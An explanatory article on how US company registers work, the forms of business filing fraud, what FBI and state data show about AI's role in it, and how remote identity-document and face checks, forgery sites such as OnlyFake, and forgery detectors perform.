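# Generative AI and identity verification in business registration

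## What a company register records and who relies on it

Business registration is the procedure by which a state enters a company in its company register, the official public list of companies, their directors and often their owners. The registrar is the official who keeps the register. Identity verification here means checking that the people named in a filing are real and that they are the ones making it. Many registrars have had little power to do this, although banks, suppliers and courts rely on the register. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, makes the problem more serious because it lowers the cost of producing false identity documents, faces, business paperwork and correspondence.

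### What goes on the record

Incorporation creates a company as a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and owe money in its own name. Founders start the process by filing a formation document. The UNIDROIT Foundation's *Summary Report for the Tenth Meeting* (2026), from a project on the design of electronic registries, notes that registration itself confers legal personality in some countries, while in others it only recognises and publicises the company's status.

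In the United States each state keeps its own register, usually under an official called the Secretary of State. *Business Filing Fraud*, a July 2026 report by the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), lists what a filing often contains: the company's name and main office address, the name and address of its registered agent, and the names and addresses of its officers, its directors and the people who set it up. Directors oversee a corporation and appoint officers to run it. A limited liability company (LLC) instead has members, who own it, and sometimes managers. A registered agent is a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts legal papers for the company, so anyone suing the company knows where to deliver them.

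That list does not include the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, unless that person is also a director or an LLC member. But an LLC member can be another company, and the list omits a corporation's shareholders.

How much the public can see depends on the state. Delaware's free search gives a company's name, file number, formation date and type, and its registered agent's contact details, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Delaware corporations name their directors in an annual report, but LLCs don't file one. Internal rules (bylaws for a corporation, an operating agreement for an LLC) stay with the company. Texas makes more information public. The Texas Secretary of State's *Business Identity Theft* page describes a portal where users can search by director, officer or LLC manager and review a company's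 filing history.

A company is in good standing when it has kept up with its obligations to the state, chiefly periodic reports and taxes. A Delaware certificate of good standing covers the company's name, formation date, legal existence and payment of annual taxes, according to Wolters Kluwer, which sells company-filing services. The certificate provides no assurance about the directors, so a company that a fraudster formed last month under an invented name can hold one. A company that stops filing loses its good standing, and in many states the Secretary of State may eventually dissolve it without going to court. A dissolved company can apply for reinstatement, in most states within a fixed period.

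### The ministerial role of the filing office

In most US states the filing office's role is ministerial, meaning that officials have no real discretion and file any document that meets the basic requirements. According to NASS, the office may have little or no authority to question or reject a document or to verify its contents. Instead, the person submitting the document affirms, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to file it and that its contents are true. Prosecutors can bring charges over a false declaration, but only if the person who signed it can be found.

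Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Filing duty of Secretary of State*, Oregon's Secretary of State need not "verify or inquire into the legality or truth" of anything in a document. The New Hampshire Business Corporation Act's *Filing Duty of Secretary of State* goes further, providing that filing creates no presumption that the information is correct and that the office is not liable for defects in the documents it records. New Hampshire's Secretary of State gained the power to cancel fraudulent filings in January 2026, one of several such changes in the states, but a fraudulent document is still on public view until it is cancelled.

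UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, describes two legal traditions in its *Legislative Guide on Key Principles of a Business Registry* (2019). In one, the registry must accept and record whatever meets basic administrative requirements, while in the other it must verify the information more thoroughly, a task that some countries give to a court or judicial registry. The United Kingdom is moving from the first tradition towards the second.

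### Why an entry is worth having

Registration gives a business what UNCITRAL calls a commercial identity, one that the state recognises. This can improve its access to banking and credit and allow it to bid for public contracts. Registration also gives trading partners notice that the owners' liability is limited, and in some countries the registered information has legal effect against everyone. A supplier deciding whether to ship goods before payment can look up the customer, at little or no cost, to check that it exists and see when it was formed. A company formed ten years ago looks less risky than one formed last week, which is part of why a fraudster might prefer to take over an old company.

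Banks start with a company's registration records and ask for more. Chase wants a corporation's articles of incorporation with the state's filing stamp and, if the company registered more than a year ago, a certificate of good standing or a status report. It also wants proof of who currently runs the company, and accepts any one of several documents, such as a corporate resolution, meeting minutes or an annual report. Hancock Whitney's *Documentation Required to Open a Business Checking Account* includes good standing with the Secretary of State, the company's federal tax number and a list of everyone authorised to act for it. Both banks also require government identification from the people who will sign. But the company wrote many of the other papers itself, and a filing stamp proves only that a state office received the document.

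Behind these checklists is a legal duty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, calls it customer due diligence. In the trade it is the know-your-customer check (KYC), or the know-your-business check (KYB) when the customer is a company. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text of the standard as FATF's Caribbean counterpart publishes it, requires a bank to do the following:

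- identify the customer and verify its identity from "reliable, independent source documents, data or information";
- identify the beneficial owner, take reasonable measures to verify that person's identity, and understand how ownership and control of the company work;
- verify the identity of anyone who acts on the customer's behalf, and verify that the customer really has authorised them;
- understand the purpose of the relationship and keep checking transactions against it.

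A bank that cannot complete these checks must refuse the account or end the relationship, and must consider reporting its suspicions. The depth of each check depends on the risk, so practice varies. Chase collects details on owners of 10% or more when it opens an account for a corporation, while Hancock Whitney uses a 25% threshold. An ordinary supplier has no equivalent duty and may check nothing beyond the register.

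The register is independent of the customer in the sense that the state keeps it, but under a ministerial system the customer supplied the contents. A bank that compares an application with the register may therefore be comparing two statements by the same person.

### Three kinds of business filing fraud

Business filing fraud means filing false or unauthorised documents with a register. NASS describes three forms of it.

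A fraudster can form a company using false information or someone's personal details without their consent. Mississippi warned in June 2025 that such cases were increasing in the state. The same year, Wyoming's Secretary of State moved to dissolve XIONGJUN Inc. after finding that it had falsely listed an address for its registered agent and principal office. Lenders and suppliers can lose money to a company like this, and people whose names or addresses appear on the filing can be linked to a business they have never heard of.

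In company hijacking, a stranger files a change to the address, officers or registered agent of a real company that is still trading, then uses the altered record to obtain loans or lines of credit. Changing the address and agent can also divert letters that might have alerted the owners.

In a revival, a stranger applies to reinstate a dissolved company and changes its details in the same process. The stranger gets a company with an old formation date and a record that the former owners have probably stopped checking. The Texas Secretary of State warns that criminals target businesses that have forfeited their status over taxes, and advises owners who stop trading to file a formal termination.

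Undoing the damage can be slow because many offices cannot restore a hijacked record on their own authority. The real owners may have to submit new filings or get a court order. Most offices also cannot dissolve a fraudulently formed company without a court. One reason for caution is that some complaints of hijacking turn out to be genuine disputes between people connected with the company, and a clerk comparing two contradictory filings has no good way to tell who is right.

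None of the three forms needs AI. NASS first took up business identity theft in 2011, long before current AI tools existed, and it attributes none of the cases in its 2026 report to them. The report mentions AI only as a way to review filings, which Indiana and North Carolina are exploring.

### Four questions inside one identity check

People who talk about "the identity check" on a company usually mean four checks: whether a person exists, whether the applicant is that person, whether that person may act for the company, and whether that person really controls it. Any one of these can fail while the other three pass. In an invented example, Larkfield Pumps, Inc. has a president and majority owner named Anna Reyes. Its bylaws let the president open bank accounts alone but require a second director's signature on any loan.

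Suppose first that Anna Reyes does not exist. Before forming the company, a woman invented the name and paired it with a child's tax number. When she goes to the bank to open an account, her face matches the Reyes documents because the photograph on them is her own. The company's papers name Reyes as president, and the woman using that name does run the business and keep its profits. Comparing her face with her documents will never expose her, because the documents describe an invented person.

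In another case, Reyes is real and honest, but the applicant is a stranger who has copied her details and is posing as her. The bank can correctly establish that Reyes exists, controls Larkfield and is authorized to open accounts for it, even though she isn't the one applying.

In the third version, Reyes applies for a loan in person and signs alone. Nobody doubts her identity or that she runs Larkfield, but the bylaws require a second signature for borrowing. If Larkfield is a Delaware company, the register will not show the problem, because the state does not collect bylaws. FATF's standard treats a person's authority to act for a company as a separate check, and so does a February 2026 draft from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, titled *Article 16 Identification and verification of the person purporting to act*.

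The last case, in which Reyes is a front director, is the hardest to catch. She is a real person, she is the one in the room, and she has full authority to open the account. But a man whose name appears nowhere pays her a monthly fee to be president and hold the shares, and he tells her what to sign.

Someone could use generative AI to forge the documents in the first case, to fake a face or voice in the second, and to produce a false board resolution in the third if they wanted to hide the problem. In the fourth case, generative AI would be of little use and better detection of fakes would not help, because everything Reyes shows the bank is genuine.

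### Synthetic, stolen, impersonated and front identities

The first kind of fraud, synthetic identity fraud, has a recognised definition, which the US Federal Reserve published in 2021 from the work of a focus group of 12 fraud experts. *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes it as combining identifying details to "fabricate a person or entity" and using the result dishonestly, for money or some other personal benefit. The group separated these details into primary and supplemental elements. Primary elements, such as a name, date of birth or Social Security number, usually identify one individual when combined. Supplemental elements, such as an address, phone number or email, can support an identity but cannot establish it. Adoption of the definition is voluntary, and it has no legal force.

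The Federal Reserve's definition of synthetic identity fraud was meant partly to help firms record their losses correctly. *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) explains that firms can mistake this fraud for ordinary credit losses or conventional identity theft. When an invented customer stops paying, the lender sees a bad debt, and no victim complains.

The Fed's definition of synthetic identity fraud covers companies because it includes the words "or entity", although most of the primary elements on the Fed's list belong to people. The nearest equivalents for a company are its registered name, register number and tax number. In a ministerial state, the office that registers the name and issues the register number does not check the applicant's identity.

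A stolen identity belongs to a real person or company, and someone else uses it without permission. Because the details are true, checking them against official records will tend to confirm them. In impersonation, the fraudster poses as a particular person to somebody who knows or expects that person, and may not need an identity document. Business email compromise (BEC), in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier by email, phone or video to redirect a payment, is one example. Identity theft and impersonation often overlap, as when the stranger applies in Reyes's name.

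With a front identity, a real person willingly poses as the one in charge of a company. There is no sharp line between this and the lawful use of nominee directors. *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a summary of FATF guidance by the Nevis FSRC, a Caribbean regulator, describes a nominee director as someone who acts on another's instructions and is never the beneficial owner. FATF wants countries to prevent the misuse of such arrangements. One option, as Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* explains, is to make nominees disclose their status and name the person instructing them. A front director is in effect a nominee whose role has not been disclosed.

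Each of these categories can occur across the three kinds of filing fraud. Someone who hijacks Larkfield's record could install a director with a synthetic identity, a director with a stolen identity or a paid front, and each would defeat a different check. The register would record a change of director in all three cases, so nobody could tell from a count of fraudulent filings alone which check failed or whether AI was involved.

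## Measuring the fraud and AI's part in it

The United States has no national count of false company filings, or of those that involved AI. The closest evidence comes from crime complaints, estimates of lenders' losses and the records of a few state filing offices. These figures were compiled for other purposes, so it matters what each one includes.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

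The FBI collects reports of online crime from the public through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025 the centre received 1,008,597 complaints, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses were $20.877 billion, up 26% on 2024. Business email compromise (BEC) accounted for $3.047 billion of these losses across 24,768 complaints, second only to investment fraud.

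The FBI gave AI its own section in IC3's annual report for the first time in the center's 25 years, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of all complaints) with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of all losses). AI's share varies a good deal by type of crime.

| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | All complaints | All losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | AI-related share of losses |
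|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime types | 1,008,597 | $20.877bn | 22,364 | $893.3m | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.649bn | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| BEC | 24,768 | $3.047bn | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $185.8m | 460 | $1.6m | 0.9% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI's examples include fake videos of celebrities endorsing investment clubs and chat software that lets a fraudster hold thousands of conversations at once. The FBI's tables do not show how many of these fraudsters had registered a company to look genuine.

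AI-related losses from BEC, the crime in the table that most directly targets companies, come to just over $30 million, or about 1% of all BEC losses. The 135 complaints behind that figure average $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. A few very large thefts could account for the difference in a group that small, so it doesn't show that AI makes BEC more lucrative.

The count of 135 may also be too low. The crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to only 13,496 complaints, which leaves about 8,900 AI-related complaints with no type. About a quarter of all IC3 complaints also have no type, so the two counts behind the 1% are at least comparable.

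### What the AI-related label means

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the label depends largely on what victims noticed and chose to write down. The FBI uses the label only for tracking, alongside similar ones for cryptocurrency and crimes against children.

Victims will often not notice that a fraudster used AI. Suppose the bookkeeper at Larkfield Pumps, the invented company from the previous section, pays a false invoice after receiving a polite email in good English. She cannot tell from the email whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. An owner whose company has been hijacked knows even less, because she sees only a changed record.

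The FBI similarly argues that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. It cites the gap between $632 million in AI-related losses and more than $8 billion in total losses. That gap doesn't show that victims are missing AI use, since it would look the same if most of these frauds used no AI. But the FBI is probably right that they miss a lot of it, for the reason the bookkeeper example illustrates.

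The label can also lead to overcounting. Under the FBI's definition, a complaint could count as AI-related if the victim bought shares in a non-existent AI start-up, even if the fraudster used no AI, or if the victim wrongly believed that a voice on the phone was cloned. The $893 million is "a floor, not a ceiling", as SecureWorld calls it, only if nearly all the labelled complaints involved AI.

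Even when a loss is correctly labeled as AI-related, AI may not have caused it. Suppose the fraudster who wrote to Larkfield's bookkeeper had already broken into a supplier's mailbox, so he knew which invoice was due and for how much, and then used a chatbot to tidy up his wording. If the bookkeeper paid $80,000 and mentioned AI in her complaint, the full amount would count as AI-related, although she might well have paid if the email had been clumsier. To measure AI's contribution, the FBI would need to know how many victims would have paid without it, and it can't learn that from complaints.

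Another approach is to look for AI's effect in total losses over time. Reported BEC losses were $2.947 billion in 2023, $2.770 billion in 2024 and $3.047 billion in 2025. They rose 3% in two years, while reported losses from all online crime rose 67%. The average BEC loss fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. If generative AI had made BEC far more effective by 2025, one might expect a steeper rise, although better defences at banks and companies could have hidden some of the effect.

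Complaints rose in 2025 by 16% for BEC and 48% for identity theft, which would fit with AI making fraud easier to attempt. But complaints of government impersonation rose 87%, and less than 1% of the losses from that crime are AI-related. Most of that increase must come from something other than AI, or from AI that victims didn't notice, and the complaints don't show which.

All of these figures also depend on victims coming forward. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, put reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and estimates of the true amount at more than $500 billion a year. It describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. When victims report so few of their losses, a small change in their willingness to report can move the reported total even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

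### Synthetic identities and the $35 billion figure

Synthetic identities are even harder to count, because lenders often record the losses as bad debts. According to the Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud*, the scope of the problem "is not clear due to inadequate reporting". The Fed's papers rely on totals from private firms, the best known of which is $35 billion a year.

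The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* gives $35 billion as an estimate of losses in 2023, citing a 2024 report by FiVerity, a vendor that sells software for detecting synthetic identities. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) also names FiVerity as the source.

FiVerity's public page for the *2024 Identity Fraud Report* gives no method for the $35 billion estimate. The company disclosed slightly more about its earlier estimate of $20 billion for 2020. FiVerity (2021) said it used "insights" from its Cyber Fraud Network, which tracks confirmed synthetic profiles across the financial industry. The national total was therefore an extrapolation from confirmed profiles in that network, but FiVerity did not explain how it calculated the total from them. If it produced the $35 billion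 figure the same way, that figure is a vendor's projection rather than a sum of recorded losses.

The $35 billion figure may be too high. FiVerity's *New Report Reveals $20 Billion Lost to Synthetic Identity Fraud* describes how a fraudster typically builds up an invented person's credit over time, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. It puts the average theft from a mature account at $90,000. At that rate, losses of $35 billion would require about 390,000 such thefts in one year.

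The $35 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with data from TransUnion, a large US credit bureau. TransUnion's *H1 2025 Omnichannel Fraud Report* (2025) put lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, a record at the time but less than a tenth of $35 billion. The estimate covers car loans, bank and retail credit cards, and unsecured personal loans. TransUnion explained in an earlier analysis that exposure means the total credit these identities have access to, so it is closer to the amount at risk than to the amount lost.

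The comparison is rough, because exposure is a snapshot and losses accumulate over a year. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) also cautions that the true exposure may be larger, because its figure covers only some kinds of credit. But fraudsters who spend months or years building up an account can't empty its credit line ten times a year. For both figures to be right, most of the losses would have to come from other kinds of lending or from identities that TransUnion missed.

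Other estimates are also far below $35 billion. The research firm Datos Insights, working with the identity-verification vendor Mitek, estimated US losses on unsecured credit at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. Socure, another vendor, predicted in 2022 that losses would reach $5 billion in 2024. Socure assumed that between 1% and 3% of accounts were synthetic, according to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years* (2022), and its forecast depends heavily on that share.

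An older figure, $6 billion for 2016, has a similar history to the $35 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) used it, along with the claim that synthetic identities caused 20% of lenders' credit losses, but warned that its figures only illustrated the potential scale. The Federal Reserve (2020) attributed both numbers to an analysis by Auriemma Group, a consultancy. The $6 billion, $20 billion and $35 billion totals come from two different firms and none is an official count, so together they don't reliably show rapid growth.

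Vendors don't agree on the recent trend either. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found that 11% of frauds in 2025 involved a synthetic identity, eight times the 2024 level, according to Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026). SentiLink, which screens applications for lenders, found that synthetic fraud fell from about 0.67% of applications to 0.48% during the second half of 2025. Both could be right, because LexisNexis measured a share of frauds and SentiLink a share of applications. An eightfold rise in a year is so large, though, that a change in how firms classify fraud may explain part of it. Equifax, another credit bureau that sells fraud tools, reports in *Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2025) that losses rose 50% from 2022 to 2023.

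Fraud is hard to measure partly because confirming it can take years. SentiLink's *What happened to identity fraud rates in 2H 2025* points out that a lender may write off a loan months or years after the application and confirm the fraud later still, if ever. A fall in confirmed cases this year could reflect applications from several years ago.

None of these estimates counts AI-created identities separately. The Federal Reserve's paper on generative AI describes how fraudsters could use the technology to produce birth certificates, pay stubs and utility bills, or to change an invented person's age after a lender rejects an application, but it does not count cases. The Fed's paper on reporting is the most relevant to company registration. It explains that criminals may open fake businesses under established synthetic identities to get business loans and card-processing services, but it gives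 no figures either.

### What the filing offices have recorded

The Indiana Secretary of State's *Business Fraud Statistics*, one of the more detailed sets of figures, lists 91 complaints about business filings from 1 August 2025 to 12 February 2026, or roughly 14 a month. Of these, 46 involved an address used without consent, 22 involved a name used without consent, and 17 involved unauthorised amendments, the category closest to company hijacking. Seven turned out to be internal business disputes. The counts add up to more than 91 because some complaints had more than one reason.

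The office removed 35 filings from the public record and took no action on 22 complaints. In six cases the business corrected its own record, and 28 cases were still pending. Staff also blocked 226 accounts and 554 transactions before any complaint arrived. These blocks are weaker evidence of fraud, because Indiana's figures don't include how many of the blocked transactions later proved fraudulent. According to NASS, Indiana's commercial screening tool assesses the risk of a transaction and comes with rules on when to block a user.

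The office also removed 168 filings after an electronic check failed and 97 after a chargeback, where a payer disputes a card payment. A stolen card could lead to a chargeback, but an honest founder's check could fail for lack of funds.

Indiana's figures can't show a trend because they give one total for six and a half months, and new rules took effect during that period, on 1 January 2026. The figures also have no category for AI.

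Axios' *Colorado's business growth marred by fraud* reported that the state had received more than 3,100 complaints about fraudulent registrations by December 2024. Officials had processed 1,703 of them and marked the registrations as bogus in 1,300 cases (76%). People who complained were therefore usually right, but the rate may differ for the remaining complaints, and the true number of false companies may not be close to 1,300.

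Jena Griswold, Colorado's Secretary of State, told lawmakers that fraudulent filings had risen at a "pretty dramatic" pace since the pandemic. She said that complaints had far exceeded expectations, and that either the state had been underestimating the fraud or the fraud had increased. The complaints alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Colorado cut its filing fee to $1 from July 2022 to June 2023, so someone could register a hundred false companies for $100, compared with $5,000 at the $50 fee that Axios reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during that period. Anyone using a rise in Colorado's filings to measure AI's effect would have to separate that effect from those of the lower fee and the end of the pandemic.

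The Mississippi Secretary of State reports a "tremendous increase" in fraudulent companies but gives no count. According to the Secretary, the most common complaint comes from people whose address or other details appear on a company they know nothing about. In Indiana, the most common complaint was also about an address used without consent.

Address complaints may be so common partly because people notice when letters for an unknown company start arriving at their house. If a fraudster revives a dissolved company whose owners have moved on, there may be nobody watching the record. If a company has an invented director and an address the fraudster controls, there is no one to complain. Complaints therefore tend to miss synthetic directors, the kind of identity that generative AI would be most useful for creating.

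NASS calls the scale of business filing fraud "difficult to quantify". Many offices lack the authority or resources to investigate reports or set up a formal complaint process. Of the 20 states that answered its recent survey, 12 track complaints or otherwise monitor fraudulent filings. A state with a clear complaint form and staff to review complaints will record more fraud than a state without them, even if criminals target both equally. Colorado's 3,100 complaints and Indiana's 91 therefore don't show which state has the bigger problem, and they cover different periods.

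### Whether any dataset links AI to false registrations

None of these datasets links AI-made documents to false company registrations. The FBI has a label for AI but no crime type for company filings. Someone who finds their name on a false company might report identity theft, and 460 identity theft complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, but the FBI does not publish how many of those involved a company. Indiana records false filings but not the tools used to make them. The estimates of synthetic identity losses mostly concern consumer credit.

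AI-made documents may still play a part in the fraud, but few are likely to appear in registry records, because an office that never asks for an identity document has none to examine. In a state with such an office, a fraudster can form a company at a stranger's address by typing the address into a form. Forged papers become useful later, when the fraudster approaches a bank, so any evidence of them would be in the bank's files.

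That may change as registries ask for more proof. Colorado planned to require a valid driver's licence from people making new registrations from July 2025, according to Axios. Colorado law also requires photo identification to reinstate a company dissolved for two years or longer, according to NASS. Offices with such rules can start to collect forged documents, but they will learn whether AI was involved only if someone examines the files and records the result.

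The firmest trend is that people report more money lost to online crime each year. Several states also report more false companies, but they don't share a method of counting. The FBI has a national figure on AI's part in fraud for only one year, so there is no trend yet. If that figure rises in the 2026 report, part of the increase may come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

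## Checking an identity document and a face by camera

A filing office that starts asking for photo identification, as Colorado has for some filings, needs a way to check it. For online filings, the usual method is remote verification, in which the applicant photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software checks the document and compares its photo with the applicant's face. Banks and formation agents use the same method, often through a specialist vendor.

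Remote verification answers only two of the four questions in an identity check: whether the person exists and whether the applicant is that person. It can't show whether Anna Reyes is authorized to borrow money for Larkfield Pumps, or whether someone is paying her to be its president.

### From the photograph to the decision

Suppose Reyes applies for Larkfield's bank account on her phone and starts by photographing her driver's licence. Some services let applicants upload an existing scan or photograph. NIST, the US standards agency, requires live capture in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), so the service must take the picture during the session and check that the document is physically there. NIST writes these guidelines for federal agencies and the identity services they use, and banks and state filing offices can follow them but generally don't have to.

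Next, software reads the name, date of birth and document number. It also reads any coded copy of the same data, such as the lines of characters at the foot of a passport page or the barcode on a US licence, and compares the two. This catches a forger who changes the printed birth date but not the barcode. It does little against organised sellers, one of whom advertised free barcode generators in 2021.

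The software then tests whether the document is authentic. It can compare the layout, typefaces and background patterns with those of genuine licences from the same state, and look for mismatched areas around the portrait or the text. It can also look for signs of copying, such as the moiré (wavy lines) that often appears in a photograph of a screen, or the printer dots that may show on a printed copy. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the chapter of the guidelines that covers these steps, sets fairly loose limits, allowing a system to accept up to 10% of false documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

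Software then compares the selfie with the portrait on the licence and accepts the pair if their similarity score is high enough. NIST's limits are much tighter for this step. The software may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. Results for any group by sex, age or skin tone may be no more than 25% worse than the overall results.

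But a photograph of Reyes would match her licence just as well as her own face does. The service therefore adds a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. A passive check analyses the selfie or a short video and requires no further action from the applicant, while an active check requires a movement, such as a turn of the head. NIST requires that fewer than 7% of attempts with a false face succeed.

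Finally, the system combines the results and passes the applicant, rejects her or sends her to a human reviewer. NIST recommends manual review to catch errors in the automatic analysis, and requires services to train and test their reviewers. A remote reviewer still has only the pictures, so he can't feel the raised lettering on Reyes's licence or put it under ultraviolet light.

These steps back each other up less than one might expect from how many there are, because the document tests and the face checks catch different frauds. The woman who invented Anna Reyes is showing her own face, so only the document tests can stop her, while a stranger using a real person's stolen licence can be stopped only by the face checks.

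### Two ways to get a false image in

A presentation attack shows the camera a false document or face, such as a printed card, a picture on a screen or a mask. An injection attack feeds false images into the system without using the camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, explains why detectors built for one type of attack can fail on the other.

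Presentation-attack detectors look largely for physical traces such as moiré, printer dots, the wrong surface or the edge of a mask. An injected image may have none of these, because nobody printed it or held it up to a lens. Defences against injection therefore start with the image's source. NIST requires services to check that a real sensor produced the image, for instance by detecting emulators, phones with their security disabled and virtual cameras (software that replaces a physical camera). It also requires them to analyse every image and video for signs of forgery. The device checks cannot detect a forged plastic card, because the phone and camera used to photograph it are genuine.

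Better liveness checks may have pushed fraudsters from showing fakes to the camera towards injecting images into the system. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing firm CLR Labs explained that good systems easily spot a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat, according to experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, because a fraudster has to present false cards by hand each time but can reuse a working injection method many times.

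A service that accepts uploaded images has neither defence at the point of capture, so a fraudster doesn't have to deceive a camera. The best-documented seller of false identity images sold to people targeting such services.

### OnlyFake

The website OnlyFake sold images of identity documents that did not exist. Its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, a 27-year-old Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers generated about 10,000 or more fakes between 2021 and 2024. They could order driver's licences for all 50 US states, US passports, Social Security cards and passports for about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000. They could choose to have the image look like a scan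 or a photograph of a document lying on a table.

Nazarenko agreed to forfeit the $1.2 million in proceeds. Press reports put the price of one image at $15, which would mean 80,000 images, so 10,000 is probably well short of the true total. The estimate is rough, since bulk discounts would raise it and other sales, such as blank templates, would lower it. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the year he had already spent in custody was enough punishment, as Law360 reported in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

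*Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* describes how the news site 404 Media used one of the images in February 2024 to pass identity verification at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Former OKX employees later said that the exchange had tightened its checks after this, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of an interview that Nazarenko gave after his release.

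Accounts differ on how much OnlyFake relied on AI. Nazarenko's advertising promised "neural networks", and Das and colleagues describe the products as AI-generated. Prosecutors did not mention AI in their press release. 404 Media, quoted in Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud*, had not seen evidence of generative AI in the documents themselves. According to PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* (2024), the backgrounds appeared to be real photographs, with the same distinctive surface turning up under different IDs, and a video advertising the site described its stock of portraits as not AI-generated.

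In *Chasing OnlyFake*, written for Resistant AI, which sells document-fraud detection, Indra (2025) traced OnlyFake through Russian-language forums. OnlyFake began as an ordinary "template farm", selling editable files of passports, licences and utility bills. A version launched in 2023 could fill in hundreds of documents from a spreadsheet. Indra concluded that AI probably produced only the portraits and signatures, and that OnlyFake used the term "AI" mainly for marketing.

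Nazarenko's account fits this fairly well. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he first edited passports by hand in Photoshop, spending up to a week on a good one. He then made templates, and later built a website that filled them in automatically. He added generative AI once it became mainstream. According to Antipov's summary, the team used it for faces and backgrounds.

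A database of good templates, filled in through a form, cut the work of forging a passport from a week to a few minutes. AI helped with the parts that a template can't supply, especially a new face for each customer. Fraud with OnlyFake's images therefore involves some AI, but it would be wrong to count all of it as fraud that AI made possible. A bank looking at one of these images could not have told which parts came from a model, and would have had little reason to care.

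### What image models copy and what they miss

OnlyFake relied on templates partly because image models were poor at drawing a whole document. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tests whether they still are. Vinogradov tried a range of publicly available models, including recent ones such as Flux-2 and Nano Banana Pro, on four tasks: generating a document from scratch, placing a clean template in a realistic scene, replacing the portrait, and adding text. Vinogradov then examined the results as a document examiner would.

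The models reproduced the layout, colours and overall structure of the documents, but the results consistently failed on close inspection. Documents generated from scratch had unreadable pseudo-text, and several models put pictures of bears on California licences. When a model replaced a portrait, it also altered parts of the card it should have left alone, smoothing away security patterns and garbling the microtext. Portraits meant to look laser-engraved came out as grey digital photographs with an artificial grain. Vinogradov concluded that the unmodified models pose a limited threat of fully authentic-looking forgeries, particularly where a check examines materials and textures.

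His qualitative study gives one expert's judgement of selected examples and doesn't measure how many forgeries a given check would catch. He also didn't try to hide the flaws afterwards, though he expects a motivated forger would. Image models change quickly, so newer ones may not make the mistakes seen in his examples.

Das and colleagues tested one such mistake, badly rendered text, more systematically. In 200 attempts to replace text on identity documents, models reproduced the characters correctly in 98% of English fields, compared with 12% for Chinese and 6% for Bengali. Wrong characters are therefore a useful clue for documents in some scripts, but almost no help with a British passport or a Texas licence. The 98% figure doesn't contradict Vinogradov's finding about text, because a model can spell a name correctly and still fail to make it look printed.

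### How often detectors miss unseen cards

Two error rates describe how well a detector works. The missed-forgery rate (APCER) is the share of forgeries it accepts as genuine, and the false-alarm rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine items it rejects. A detector gives each image a score and rejects those beyond a cut-off, so moving the cut-off to reduce one error rate increases the other. Either rate alone is nearly meaningless, because a detector that rejects every image has a missed-forgery rate of zero.

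Das and colleagues measured both rates for nine publicly available models. Four were general-purpose models (two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5), and the rest were research systems, most of them built or adapted to detect forgeries. The researchers used generative editing to make 140 invented cards, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, for 560 images of forgeries. They added 136 images of genuine documents. None of the models had seen these cards or their templates before.

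At the usual cut-off score of 0.5, the models missed between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. The false-alarm rate, which this cut-off does not fix, ranged from 0% to 82%. GPT-5 missed 37.14% of forgeries and rejected 5.88% of genuine documents. One research system missed 32.14% of forgeries but rejected 82.35% of genuine documents.

The researchers also set each model's cut-off so that it missed only 10%, 5% or 1% of forgeries, and recorded how many genuine documents it rejected. At 1%, every model rejected at least 73% of genuine documents, and two rejected all of them. When the researchers set the cut-offs to make the two error rates equal, three of the specialised systems did about as well as chance, and GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, at about 14%.

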